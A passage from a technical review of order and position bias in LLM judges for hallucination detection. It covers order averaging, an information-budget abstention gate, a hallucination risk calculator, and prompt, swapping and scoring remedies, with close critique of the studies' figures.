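In *Hearing the Order*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) compared a majority vote over the 4 cyclic orders with one over all 24 orders, using six models that process audio and four-option questions from four datasets. Averaged over every model and dataset, the cyclic vote raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points and the full vote by 4.2. The 20 further calls per question that the full vote needs therefore added about half as much accuracy as the first three extra calls. Voting usually reduced the measured bias too, but for Gemini-2.0-Flash, which had little bias to begin with, the relative spread of accuracy across positions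 grew slightly under cyclic voting on all four datasets.

Ten passages have over 3.6 million possible orders, so a developer has to sample them. A small sample may be enough. When Xu and colleagues reordered score options, about three random orders gave most of the improvement that ten orders gave.

### The order-averaging decomposition

Averaging can improve the judge's probabilities even when it doesn't change the verdicts. The usual measure is log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the judge gives to the correct answer. Log loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

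Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, prove how much of this loss comes from using a single order. Let *b* be the ideal probabilities for the possible answers, *q*_g the model's probabilities under order *g*, and *q̄* the average of *q*_g over the orders. KL(*b* ‖ *q*) is the extra log loss from using *q* in place of *b*. Then

average over *g* of KL(*b* ‖ *q*_g) = KL(*b* ‖ *q̄*) + *J*,

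where

*J* = average over answers *y* drawn from *b* of [ln *q̄*(*y*) − average over *g* of ln *q*_g(*y*)].

The left side is the average loss from using one order. The first term on the right is the loss after averaging, and *J* is the order-averaging gain. *J* is never negative because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. This is Jensen's inequality, so *J* is also called the Jensen gap.

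In the margin example the correct answer is known, so *b* gives it a probability of 1 and KL equals the log loss. With a margin of 0.4, the two orders have log losses of 0.22 and 1.04, which average 0.63. The averaged probability has a log loss of 0.55, a gain of 0.08. With a margin of −0.3, the judge is still wrong after averaging, but the gain is larger, at 0.15, as the loss falls from 0.97 to 0.82.

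The theorem guarantees an improvement over the average single order, but not over every order. Putting the faithful answer first would have done better than averaging in both cases, but a developer can't choose that order without already knowing which answer is faithful.

The theorem also requires *b* to be the same for every order, so reordering must not change the task. Chlon and colleagues illustrate this condition by resetting the position numbers that Qwen2.5-7B uses, which removed information about where each example stood in the prompt. On a task where order was irrelevant, the variation between orders fell by a factor of about 21 and log loss rose by only 0.02, but when the first example had a special meaning, log loss rose from 0.12 to 0.66. Averaging over orders would discard the same kind of information from a timeline or a chain of argument.

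Averaging over orders produced a real but tiny gain on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Chlon and colleagues put eight worked examples before each of 1,200 questions and averaged Qwen2.5-7B's probabilities over 16 random orders of the examples, without reordering the answer options. Log loss fell from 0.7235 for the average single order to 0.7212. The improvement over the usual order was small enough to be due to chance. The change in accuracy, from 69.9% for the average single order to 70.1%, could also be due to chance. The averaged prediction got 359 questions wrong, and the model had got 319 of those wrong under all 16 orders.

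The gain can be larger when the model reads source passages. On 3,059 factual questions with 3 to 60 evidence chunks each, the order-averaging gain was 0.104 per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B. This task is closer to a hallucination check than MMLU is, but the models answered questions rather than judging answers. The gain differed tenfold between two models of similar size, so a developer can't assume a typical value.

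### Fewer changes, more consistent errors

Averaging can make a judge look better than it is. If the averaged verdict always uses the same two orders, swapping the answers can't change it, so the judge's position consistency is 100% by construction. For the pair with a margin of −0.3, the judge was right in one order and wrong in the other, but after averaging it is wrong whichever answer comes first.

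Ok and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, combining each order with its reversal by multiplying the two probabilities for each option. On questions with at least three options, accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every tested order rose by 6.2 points. On about 16% of questions, the model's answer stopped changing with the order, and almost two in five of those answers were wrong. In nine out of ten of these wrong cases, the model had already been choosing that option most often.

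Ok and colleagues also explain why a single bias score can hide this. When every option appears equally often in every position, the unevenness of a model's picks equals the flip rate times the positional skew, which measures how unevenly the changing answers are spread over the positions. Combining an order with its reversal mainly lowered the flip rate, while PriDe, which estimates a model's preference for each letter and divides it out, mainly lowered the skew. Both reduced how much accuracy depended on the correct option's position, from 16.7 points to 8.2 with reversal and 9.6 with PriDe. Only reversal reduced the share of model pairs that changed rank between orders, from 15.4% to 10.6%.

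None of these models was judging hallucinations, but the practical lesson still applies because a misjudgement remains after averaging in any task. A developer who averages over orders should measure accuracy on labelled answers before and after averaging, and should never report higher consistency as the improvement.

### More orders or a more precise model

Every extra order requires another model call, which uses resources that could go to something else. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, studied the trade-off between averaging over more orders and storing a model's weights in more bits, for people who run a model on their own machine. Using fewer bits reduces the resources each call needs but can make the model less accurate. They tested Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, with simulated precisions from 3 to 16 bits and averages over one to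 four cyclic orders. They measured resource use by how much weight data the model has to read, counting one 16-bit call as 1.

Averaging four orders at 16 bits raised accuracy from 49.4% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 67.4% to 71.2% for the larger one. Adding the second order produced more than half of each gain. The table shows whether the extra orders made up for lower precision. Positive numbers mean they did, and an asterisk marks differences that chance could explain.

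| Comparison | Cost | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits, two orders, against 16 bits, one order | 0.78 / 1.00 | +4.1 points | +3.2 points |
| 8 bits, two orders, against 16 bits, one order | 1.03 / 1.00 | +3.0 | +2.8 |
| 4 bits, two orders, against 8 bits, one order | 0.53 / 0.52 | −8.3 | −2.1 |
| 4 bits, four orders, against 16 bits, one order | 1.06 / 1.00 | −1.7* | −0.7* |

Averaging over more orders worked better when the lower-precision model was still about as accurate as the original. At 3 bits, both models were close to guessing, and averaging four orders barely helped. Khan and colleagues' rule for these two models is to use 6-bit weights and use the remaining budget for up to four orders. If the machine can process several orders together, it reads the weights only once, so the extra orders add almost nothing by this measure.

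Khan and colleagues got similar accuracy whether they averaged probabilities, averaged log-probabilities or took a majority vote. Averaging did bring the models' stated confidence closer to their actual accuracy. The typical gap fell from 18 points to 3 for the smaller model at 16 bits, and from 24 to 8 for the larger. This matters to developers who want to send a judge's uncertain verdicts to human reviewers.

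The models in this study are tiny by current standards and answered questions directly, so the 6-bit rule may not hold for a larger judge. Developers who pay per call usually can't choose the precision, but they face a similar choice between several calls to a cheap judge and one call to a better one. They can settle it only by comparing both options on their own labelled answers.

### How many orders to use

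The first step is the repetition control, which tests whether reordering the options changes a judge's answers more often than repeating the same prompt does. If it doesn't, averaging over orders is pointless. Ok and colleagues ran this control on three closed models with MMLU questions. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.7% of its answers when they repeated the prompt and 1.6% when they reordered the options. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 6.2% and 6.7%. Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers detectably more often with reordering (21.0%) than with repetition (16.8%). For a judge like the first two, averaging over several orders would do little more than averaging over several repeats of one order.

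If order does matter, the number of calls needed depends on the developer's purpose. Randomizing the order is usually enough to compare two systems over thousands of pairs. Reliable verdicts on individual cases require both orders for two answers or two labels, and a full cycle for a scale with *k* options.

For passages, the gain from each further order shrinks quickly. When predictions differ only a little between orders, averaging over *m* random orders captures about 1 − 1/*m* of the log-loss gain from averaging over all of them, which is half with two orders, three quarters with four and seven eighths with eight. Chlon and colleagues' results on multiple-choice questions made from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, follow this pattern closely. Log loss fell from 1.542 with one order to 1.516 with two, 1.502 with four and 1.495 with eight, while accuracy stayed at about 43%.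 Four orders are a reasonable starting point, and a pilot on labelled answers can test whether using eight makes a difference.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much judges' verdicts vary, suggests swapping only a handful of nearly tied pairs, because swapping the whole benchmark would roughly double the cost. The margin example gives a cutoff for choosing them. If position always adds 1.0 to the log-odds of the first answer shown, swapping can overturn a verdict only when the first answer won with a probability below 0.88. A win for the second answer would survive the swap, because it happened despite the bias. Real shifts vary from pair to pair, so the developer should test the cutoff on pairs judged in both orders.

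Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, apply a similar idea to repeated calls, making more calls for the items whose scores vary most. For the same total number of calls, this reduced the worst error in the estimated scores compared with dividing the calls equally. The same approach could be used to choose which answers to judge in more orders, though their experiments didn't vary the order.

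If most of a judge's errors on labelled answers are the same in every order, the money for extra calls is better spent on a stronger judge or on people to check its verdicts.

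## Abstaining when the order of evidence changes the answer

When a judge's probabilities shift too much with the order of the evidence, a system can withhold a verdict and either pass the case to a person or look for more evidence. *Predictable Compression Failures* (Chlon, Karim and Chlon, 2025) proposes a rule for when to abstain. Leon Chlon also led the work on the order-averaging gain described in the previous section.

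The first version of *Predictable Compression Failures* had the subtitle *Why Language Models Actually Hallucinate*. The version at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a more modest subtitle, *Order Sensitivity and Information Budgeting for Evidence-Grounded Binary Adjudication*. The ICML summary limits the method to answers that someone can check, such as whether the evidence supports or refutes a claim.

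This is close to what a hallucination judge does. The test collection, Factuality Slice, has 3,059 items, each with two possible outcomes and 3 to 60 evidence chunks. It draws on FEVER, a set of claims paired with Wikipedia sentences that support or refute them, and on the factual question sets HotpotQA, NQ-Open and PopQA. It also includes control items whose evidence is insufficient or out of date. Each item keeps all its supporting sentences, and the remaining chunks are sentences on the same topic that don't contain the answer.

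### How far reordering can move a probability

Let *q*_π be the probability the model gives to one outcome, such as "supported", when the chunks are in order π, and let *q̄* be the average over all orders. The dispersion is the average distance between *q*_π and *q̄*. It is 0 if order has no effect, and it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the orders give a probability of 0 and half give 1.

Chlon and colleagues prove an upper limit on the dispersion under this model of how order works:

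log-odds of *q*_π = *a* + Σ *w*ᵢ ψ(place of chunk *i*).

Here *a* is fixed for each item, the weights *w*ᵢ measure how much each chunk matters and add up to 1, and ψ is the effect of position in the list. The main assumption is that moving from place *r* to place *r* + 1 changes ψ by at most *C*/*r*. Moving from first to second place can therefore change ψ by up to *C*, but moving from tenth to eleventh can change it by at most *C*/10.

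The proof has four steps:

1. The average distance from *q̄* is no larger than the average distance between the probabilities for two random orders.
2. The logistic curve is never steeper than 1/4, so a difference in probability is at most a quarter of the difference in log-odds.
3. Because the weights add up to 1, the difference in log-odds is on average no larger than the difference in ψ between two random places.
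4. Adding up the steps of *C*/*r* between two random places among *n* gives at most about *C*(*H*ₙ − 3/2), where *H*ₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, which is roughly ln *n* + 0.58.

The dispersion is therefore at most about (*C*/4)(*H*ₙ − 3/2), which grows with the logarithm of the number of chunks. (The first version of the paper prints ln *n* − 3/2 in the brackets, which omits the 0.58.)

The limit grows logarithmically because the effect of a move is assumed to shrink as 1/*r*. If the effect shrinks faster, the limit stops growing as chunks are added, and if it shrinks more slowly, the limit grows faster than a logarithm. The assumption also ignores whether particular chunks are next to each other. It implies that moves near the end of a long list matter little, which doesn't fit Claude-4.5-haiku's recovery toward the end of the Balzac texts. A language model that gives extra weight to the last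 passages would need a larger *C*.

The limit is also loose. With *C* = 1 and 60 chunks it is about 0.8, but dispersion can never exceed 0.5. A more general theorem in the paper drops the additive formula and requires only that the total effect of moving each chunk has a limit. Another result needs no assumption about places because its limit is calculated from the model's probabilities under each order, but anyone with those probabilities can calculate the dispersion directly.

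### The measured slopes

Chlon and colleagues measured the dispersion on all 3,059 items with two small open-weight models, using up to 16 orders per item, and fitted the line *a* + *b* ln *n*. The slope *b* was 0.377 for Qwen2-7B (interval 0.319 to 0.435) and 0.147 for Llama-3.1-8B (0.109 to 0.184). The line accounted for 74% of the variation for Qwen and 52% for Llama.

The paper presents this as confirmation of the theorem, but the theorem gives only an upper limit, which a dispersion that never grew would also satisfy. Qwen's slope is also puzzlingly large. Going from 3 to 60 chunks would raise the dispersion by 0.377 × ln 20 = 1.13, more than twice the largest possible value. Either the slope is on some scale other than probability, or the line can't hold over the whole range. Llama's slope implies a rise of 0.44, which is possible but very large. It seems safer to use the slopes only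 to conclude that Qwen is more sensitive to order than Llama, and not to predict probabilities.

Chlon and colleagues divided each list of chunks into six bands and shuffled the chunks only within their band. In a list of 60, no chunk could move more than nine places, and in a list of six or fewer, none moved. The main test therefore doesn't show what happens when decisive evidence moves from the front of the prompt to the back. A separate check suggests that the restriction may not matter much, since the slope was 0.245 with three bands and 0.291 with unrestricted shuffling.

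The order-averaging gains for Qwen and Llama in the previous section come from these items and also need a caveat, because Chlon and colleagues scored the probability of the answer the model preferred in the original order, whether or not it was correct.

### The information-budget inequality

The second part of the theory compares the model's predictions with a reference distribution *P*, which says how likely each outcome should be. Let *S*_π be the model's distribution under order π. The paper defines the information budget as the average divergence between them:

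Δ̄ = average over π of KL(*P* ‖ *S*_π).

It is measured in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. If *P* gives an outcome the probability *p*, and the model gives it *q̄* on average, then

Δ̄ ≥ *p* ln(*p*/*q̄*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q̄*)].

The right side is the divergence between two weighted coins, written KL(*p* ‖ *q̄*) below. In the proof, we first average the model's predictions, which can't increase their divergence from *P*, as with the order-averaging gain. We then group all outcomes into two, which can't increase it either.

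For example, raising a probability to 0.95 takes at least 1.994 nats from 0.10 and about 6.4 nats from 0.001. The paper calls the inequality the Expectation-level Decompression Law and treats Δ̄ as the information available for answering. On this view, a model hallucinates when it has too little information to raise the probability of an unlikely outcome to the required reliability.

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't fully support this interpretation. Δ̄ measures how far the model's predictions are from the reference, whether or not the evidence accounts for the difference. The inequality also shows only that the model can't reach the target with a budget below the required amount. It doesn't guarantee that a larger budget is enough.

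### Bits-to-Trust and the Information Sufficiency Ratio

The abstention rule compares the budget with the amount needed to reach a target reliability *p*\*, such as 0.95. The paper calls that amount Bits-to-Trust, though it is in nats:

B2T = KL(*p*\* ‖ *q*_lo),

where *q*_lo is the lowest probability the model gives to the outcome in any of the tested orders. The Information Sufficiency Ratio is

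ISR = Δ̄ / B2T.

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Shuffle the evidence into several orders (six in the paper's audit) and run the model on each.
2. Record the probability of the outcome under each order, and find the lowest.
3. For each order, calculate ln[*P*(*y*)/*S*_π(*y*)] for the outcome *y*, limit it to between −6 and 6 nats so that one extreme value can't dominate, and average the results to get Δ̄.
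4. Calculate B2T and the ISR. Answer if the ISR is at least 1. Otherwise abstain, or get more evidence and try again.

The paper also suggests a graded version, in which a system refuses below 0.5, hedges between 0.5 and 1, and answers above 1.

A related measure, Risk of Hallucination, is 1 minus the highest reliability possible within the budget. With *q̄* = 0.10, the highest reliability is 0.689 for a budget of 1 nat and 0.951 for 2 nats, so the risks are 0.311 and 0.049. The true error rate can be higher than these minimums, so a low figure does not guarantee safety.

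### What the gate does when it knows the answer

The paper's audit took the reference from the gold label, the answer the dataset records as correct. The reference therefore gives the correct outcome a probability of 1, and each order adds its log loss, −ln *q*_π, to the budget. As a result, the budget grows as the model gets worse.

The table applies the formulas to six orders with a target of 0.95. The first column gives the probability of the correct outcome.

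| Six orders | Δ̄ | B2T | ISR | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 in all six | 2.303 | 1.994 | 1.15 | answer |
| 0.10 in five, 0.30 in one | 2.119 | 1.994 | 1.06 | answer |
| 0.50 in all six | 0.693 | 0.495 | 1.40 | answer |
| 0.90 in all six | 0.105 | 0.017 | 6.31 | answer |
| 0.90 in five, 0.30 in one | 0.288 | 0.963 | 0.30 | abstain |

In the first row, the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to the wrong outcome in every order, and the gate lets it answer. In the last row, the model is right in five of six orders, and its average probability of 0.80 also gives the right verdict, but the gate abstains. The gate responds to how much worse the worst order is than the typical one, so it allows an answer when all the orders agree, even if the model is wrong.

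This holds for any shared probability up to about 0.98. Above that, the formula as written leads to abstention even though the model is almost certain of the correct outcome, because the divergence also grows as the probability rises above the target. The paper lists a B2T of zero for a fully certain model, so its software apparently accepts any probability above the target.

The first row is the more serious case for a hallucination judge. If a judge accepts the invented claim about Aldery Bridge's funding with equal confidence whatever the order of the evidence, the gate will let that verdict through, even with the correct label included in its calculation.

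The result also depends on how many orders the developer tries. Adding orders can lower *q*_lo but never raise it, while the average budget stays roughly the same, so the gate tends to become stricter. Chlon and colleagues recommend starting with three orders and going to six only if the ISR is below 1. In the last row, three randomly chosen orders would leave out the bad one half the time, and the system would then answer without running the other three.

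### Varying the number of supporting chunks

The second experiment tested whether more supporting evidence reduces hallucinations. Chlon and colleagues gave every prompt four chunks and randomly set how many of them were supporting evidence, from zero to three. Because the total was always four, a longer prompt could not explain the result.

Increasing the number of supporting chunks from zero to three raised the share of questions answered by 37.5 percentage points and accuracy by 45.6 points, and reduced hallucinations by 17.6 points. Accuracy overtook the hallucination rate at about one supporting chunk. The paper also estimates that each extra nat of budget reduced hallucinations by 12.7 percentage points, and by about 11 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

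Because the number of supporting chunks was random, the experiment is good evidence that relevant passages reduce hallucinations in this task. One weakness is that, for questions from NQ-Open and PopQA, a sentence counted as supporting if it contained the answer's wording, even though it might not support the answer.

The evidence that the budget explains the effect is much weaker. The first version reports a correlation of 0.80 between the number of supporting chunks and the budget, but the appendix of a revised version gives −0.80. With the gold label as the reference, the negative sign makes more sense, because supporting evidence raises the probability of the correct outcome and so lowers the log loss. But then hallucinations would fall as the budget falls, while both versions report fewer hallucinations for each additional nat, so these claims can't all be true of the same budget.

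### An audit with 78 wrong answers and no hallucinations

In the third experiment, Chlon and colleagues tested the gate on 528 held-out items, using a version of Gemma-2-9B fine-tuned on FEVER, HotpotQA, NQ-Open and PopQA. They fixed the six orders, the limit of 6 nats and the cutoff of 1 before scoring. The system abstained on 24.1% of items and answered 80.5% of the rest correctly. The reported hallucination rate was close to zero, with an interval of 0.0% to 0.7%.

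The percentages correspond to roughly these counts:

| Result | Items | Share of all 528 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 127 | 24.1% |
| Answered correctly | 323 | 61.2% |
| Answered wrongly | 78 | 14.8% |

If every wrong answer were a hallucination, the rate would be 14.8% of all items, or 19.5% of the answers given. The figures are therefore consistent only if the audit defines hallucination more narrowly. The ICML summary mentions "unsupported answers", so the audit may define a hallucination as an answer given without enough evidence, and treat a wrong answer given with enough evidence as an ordinary error. If the audit uses the ISR to determine what counts as enough evidence, a gate that refuses every item with an ISR below 1 will have a hallucination rate of zero by definition.

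The experiment with supporting chunks also suggests a third category of answers, neither right nor hallucinated. If all its figures are shares of the same items and every answer were either right or a hallucination, the answer rate should have risen by 45.6 − 17.6 = 28.0 points, but it rose by 37.5. The audit's results don't show how the 78 errors were classified, so the figures remain unreconciled. The denominator is also uncertain, because an upper limit of 0.7% fits zero hallucinations among all 528 items, while zero among 401 answers would give about 0.9%.

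The audit reports 96.2% "boundary alignment", apparently the share of items that fell on the expected side of the ISR cutoff. The figure changed little with the settings, from 94.7% with three orders to 97.1% with twelve. What it means for accuracy is hard to say, because an accompanying table doesn't match the algorithm. These are four of its eight rows:

| *q̄* | Δ̄ | B2T | ISR | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
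| 0.000 | 0.83 | 5.29 | 0.16 | refuse |
| 0.167 | 2.64 | 2.48 | 1.06 | answer |
| 0.500 | 2.81 | 0.98 | 2.87 | answer |
| 1.000 | 2.95 | 0.00 | ∞ | answer |

If *q̄* is the probability of the correct outcome and the gold label is the reference, the budget should fall from the limit of 6 nats in the first row to zero in the last, but it rises. One possible explanation is that *q̄* is the share of orders in which the model answered at all. Seven of the eight values in the full table are multiples of one sixth, as they would be with six orders, and the paper defines its dispersion measure in terms of answering or refusing. If *q̄* is that share, the alignment figure may mostly measure how well the gate's decisions match the model's own tendency to refuse.

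A bigger obstacle to using these results is that the audit's gate took the gold label (the correct answer) as an input. A hallucination detector has to work on answers nobody has checked, so the gate's error and abstention rates don't predict how a detector without the gold label would perform. The paper also doesn't compare the gate with other detectors or plot how errors change as the system abstains more often. Chlon and colleagues say such comparisons serve a different goal, while theirs is to decide, before the model answers, whether it has enough information.

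### Replacing the gold label

The algorithm can use an estimate of *P* in place of the true distribution. For outputs such as computer code or chains of reasoning, Chlon and colleagues suggest checks with a yes-or-no result, such as unit tests, explicit constraints or a scoring rubric. A unit test is a good substitute because it runs the code and doesn't depend on a model's opinion. Hallucination detection rarely has a check that objective. If another language-model judge applies the rubric, its order bias affects the estimate of *P*.

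The judge's averaged prediction doesn't work as a substitute in this formula. If the judge gives the same probability in every order, such as 0.90, its predictions all equal the average, so the budget is zero and the gate abstains.

Chlon and colleagues tested only decisions with two outcomes, where the inequality is tightest, and left labels such as "partly supported" to later work. They also call for a systematic study of how order effects vary with model size. According to the ICML summary, the method isn't meant to solve hallucination in open-ended text. A developer could split a long answer into claims and test each one, but would then need a reference for every claim.

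### The hallucination risk calculator

An open-source tool called hallbayes tries to apply the same formulas without a gold label. According to SourcePulse's *hallbayes* summary, the tool makes several weakened copies of the user's prompt. If the prompt contains evidence, the tool erases or reorders it; otherwise, it masks names, numbers and titles. It then compares the model's behaviour on the full prompt with its behaviour on the weakened copies.

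By default, it measures whether the model answers or refuses, so the model's own decision on the full prompt takes the place of the correct answer. The risk estimate uses the average over the weakened prompts as *q̄*, and the gate uses the lowest value as *q*_lo.

Haystack is a framework for building question-answering systems. Its tutorial *Calculating a Hallucination Score with the OpenAIChatGenerator* prints the hallucination-scoring tool's results for GPT-4o on questions about the Nobel Prize in Physics.

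| Question | Δ̄ | B2T | ISR | "Risk bound" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 winners, no evidence | 8.21 | 1.89 | 4.33 | 0.000 | answer |
| 2019 winners, evidence supplied | 12.00 | 1.89 | 6.33 | 0.541 | answer |
| 2022 winners, evidence doesn't cover that year | 0.00 | 1.89 | 0.00 | 1.000 | refuse |

The tool's decisions are sensible, but its risk figures don't make sense. Adding a press release that names the winners raised the stated risk from zero to 54%, and the tool's decision was still to answer. The cause seems to be how the software handles zeros. A B2T of 1.8947 with a target of 0.95 corresponds to a minimum, *q*_lo, of 1/9, but a risk of 0.541 with a budget of 12 nats requires an average, *q̄*, of about one in a trillion, and an average can't be lower than the minimum. Most likely, the model refused every weakened prompt, and the software replaced the resulting zero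 with 1/9 in one formula and a tiny number in the other. Using 1/9 in both would have made the risk bound zero.

The calculator also doesn't check whether the evidence is correct. If the press release had named the wrong winners, GPT-4o would probably have answered just as readily, and the gate would have passed the answer. That might be acceptable in a faithfulness check, since the answer would match its source. But the calculator measures only whether the content made the model likely to answer, so the gate could also pass an answer that misrepresents the source.

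SourcePulse lists two known problems with the tool. It may abstain on arithmetic questions because the model recognizes the pattern even in the weakened prompts, so the full prompt seems to add little information. It can also fail when *q*_lo is close to zero, which makes B2T very large. Suggested fixes include setting a minimum for *q*_lo or changing the outcome from "answer or refuse" to "correct or incorrect", though the second fix again requires a way to judge correctness.

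Haystack has archived the experimental package that contained the calculator and did not add it to its main framework. The original repository, leochlon's *hallbayes*, now hosts a different tool, Berry, which checks coding assistants' claims against collected evidence. Berry needs the probabilities a model gives to individual tokens. It supports Gemini and OpenAI-compatible services, but not Anthropic's models, because Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface doesn't return those probabilities.

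There still appear to be no independent tests of the calculator or the paper's gate. In the Hacker News forum discussion *Hallucination Risk Calculator* (2025), one user complained that neither the repository nor the earlier Chlon paper it linked to demonstrated that the method could predict hallucinations. The later audit doesn't resolve the complaint, because its gate used the gold label.

A useful test would run the gate on several hundred answers that people have already checked, half of them hallucinated, and withhold the labels until the gate has made all its decisions. The tester could then count the errors among the verdicts it lets through. If the gate abstains on 24% of the answers, the tester should compare it with two simpler rules that abstain at the same rate: one that drops the verdicts with the lowest average confidence, and one that drops those whose probabilities vary most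 between orders. The gate's extra formulas are worth using only if it lets through fewer errors than both rules.

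## Correcting verdicts with prompts, calibration and statistical models

Abstaining leaves some cases without a verdict, and judging every case in several orders multiplies the number of calls. A developer can instead keep the same judge and change the prompt, adjust the probabilities it returns, or fit a statistical model to many verdicts. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies on general answer comparisons and exam questions, so their value for hallucination checks is uncertain.

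### Telling the judge to ignore order

Adding an instruction to the judge's prompt takes one sentence and needs no data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, recommends telling the judge that the order of the responses should not influence its evaluation.

Telling judge models to avoid position biases can backfire. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey, of the research organisation the Collective Intelligence Project, found that "Response B" won about 61% of the time across eight models choosing between two responses. When the labels were "(A)" and "(B)", the instruction raised the models' preference for the second option by more than 5 percentage points. It had different effects with other labels. In one setup that had been more balanced, it reduced option A's share to 26.6%.

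Padolsey doesn't report how many trials produced these figures, so they are better evidence that the instruction can do harm than of how often it does. The harm may occur because the instruction doesn't specify which way the judge leans or how far, so a judge that tries to compensate may overshoot. Neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced the lean by 4 to 7 points, though a preference often remained.

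*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, in which the judge examines its own verdict for bias and then reconsiders it. The study measures position bias only by consistency, which can rise without any gain in accuracy. The extra step also requires at least one more call, which the developer could instead use to run the judge with the order swapped.

None of these tests isolates hallucination detection, but *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) has a design that would suit such a test. It shows judges each pair of a factual and a hallucinated answer in both orders, and a developer could run this swap test with and without the instruction. For a yes/no check of one answer, the instruction would mention the labels and passages, and the developer could measure its effect with the label-order test.

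### Reasoning, rubrics and swapping compared

Soumik (2026) compared nine judging strategies, none of which was a plain instruction to ignore order. The paper shares its main title, *Judging the Judges*, with Shi and colleagues' study. Five judges each compared 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label.

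| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | reasoning | swap | combined | LLMBar: plain | reasoning | swap | combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.2 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 58.8 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 70.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.4 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 62.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 60.0 | 53.5 |
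| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 78.5 | 81.0 |

"Reasoning" means the judge had to analyse the answers step by step before giving its verdict. "Swap" means the judge was called twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and disagreement between the two verdicts counted as a tie. "Combined" adds reasoning and a five-part scoring rubric to the swap.

Reasoning never lowered agreement, and it raised agreement substantially for Claude Sonnet 4. The other judges gained at most 4 points, and on MT-Bench the study could reliably detect only differences of about 4 to 5 points or more. The rubric alone changed agreement on MT-Bench by between −1 and +2 points, and lowered Llama's agreement on LLMBar by 8 points.

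Swapping looks harmful on LLMBar largely because of the scoring. One answer is always better there, so every tie counts as an error, and a rule that turns wins into ties can raise the score only by chance. On MT-Bench, 24% of the human labels are ties, so the same rule sometimes turns a wrong verdict into a right one. Soumik advises against swapping on data like LLMBar, but that doesn't apply to a developer who sends the ties to a person.

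Soumik also calls position bias negligible, at no more than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. But that figure comes from 50 pairs of identical answers, and such a test can miss bias on answers that differ. On the real MT-Bench pairs, swapping the answers produced 33 to 69 more ties per judge, or 8% to 17% of all pairs. Some of those ties may reflect chance, but they suggest that order still matters.

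There is little evidence that reasoning and a rubric make verdicts less dependent on order. Soumik argues that they do, because Claude Sonnet 4 gave 131 ties with the plain swap and only 50 with the combined method. But in a single order, Claude gave 98 ties with the plain prompt and 14 with reasoning, so the drop may only show that it became less likely to call a tie. GPT-4o had 83 ties under both methods, and the other three judges had more under the combined one. A developer can easily ask for reasoning or add a rubric in a yes/no check of one answer. These changes may improve accuracy, but the order effect still needs to be measured separately.

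### Splitting and aligning the answers

An older method rearranges the answers so that neither comes entirely first. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Split and Merge*, called it PORTIA. It works as follows:

1. Find the sentence boundaries in both answers.
2. Cut each answer into the same number of segments of similar length, and alternate them in the prompt, so that the first segment of one answer stands next to the first segment of the other.
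3. Run the judge in both orders, and accept the verdict if the two runs agree.
4. If they disagree, look for cuts that give matching segments the most words in common, and run both orders again. If the runs still disagree, return no verdict.

The method needs no labelled data and makes two or four calls per pair. On MT-Bench answers, with a prompt that asked only which answer was better, it raised GPT-4's consistency from 93.4% to 97.0%, GPT-3.5's from 78.1% to 88.6% and Claude 2's from 28.3% to 83.3%. The gains were much smaller for some combinations of judge and prompt. For example, Qwen's consistency on a graded preference scale rose only from 8.1% to 9.4%.

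Part of the gain comes from the second attempt, because a judge that chose at random between two verdicts would agree with itself half the time on one attempt, but three quarters of the time if it could try again after a disagreement. There is some evidence that the verdicts also improved, since GPT-3.5 with PORTIA agreed more with five human raters than GPT-4 did without it.

Li and colleagues didn't test alignment on hallucination detection. It might help by putting two conflicting dates for the reopening of Aldery Bridge side by side, but a cut in the wrong place could separate a claim from the sentence that qualifies it. The method also can't be used on a single answer, because there is nothing to interleave. Li and colleagues left out single-answer scoring because they thought position bias did not arise there, but Xu and colleagues' results on score lists have since contradicted that.

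### Using the whole score distribution

A judge that scores an answer from 1 to 5 usually reports only its most probable score. If the developer can see the probability of each score, the probability-weighted mean keeps more information. Suppose the judge gives one answer probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for scores of 3, 4 and 5, and gives another answer 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The most probable score is 4 for both, so they tie, but the means are 4.3 and 3.7.

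Wang, Zhang and Choi, in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared using the mean of a judge's score distribution with using its most likely score. They tested four judges on MT-Bench and RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known better answer. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When judges scored RewardBench answers one at a time without reasoning first, the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Much of the benefit came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores were tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean identified the better answer in 72% of those.

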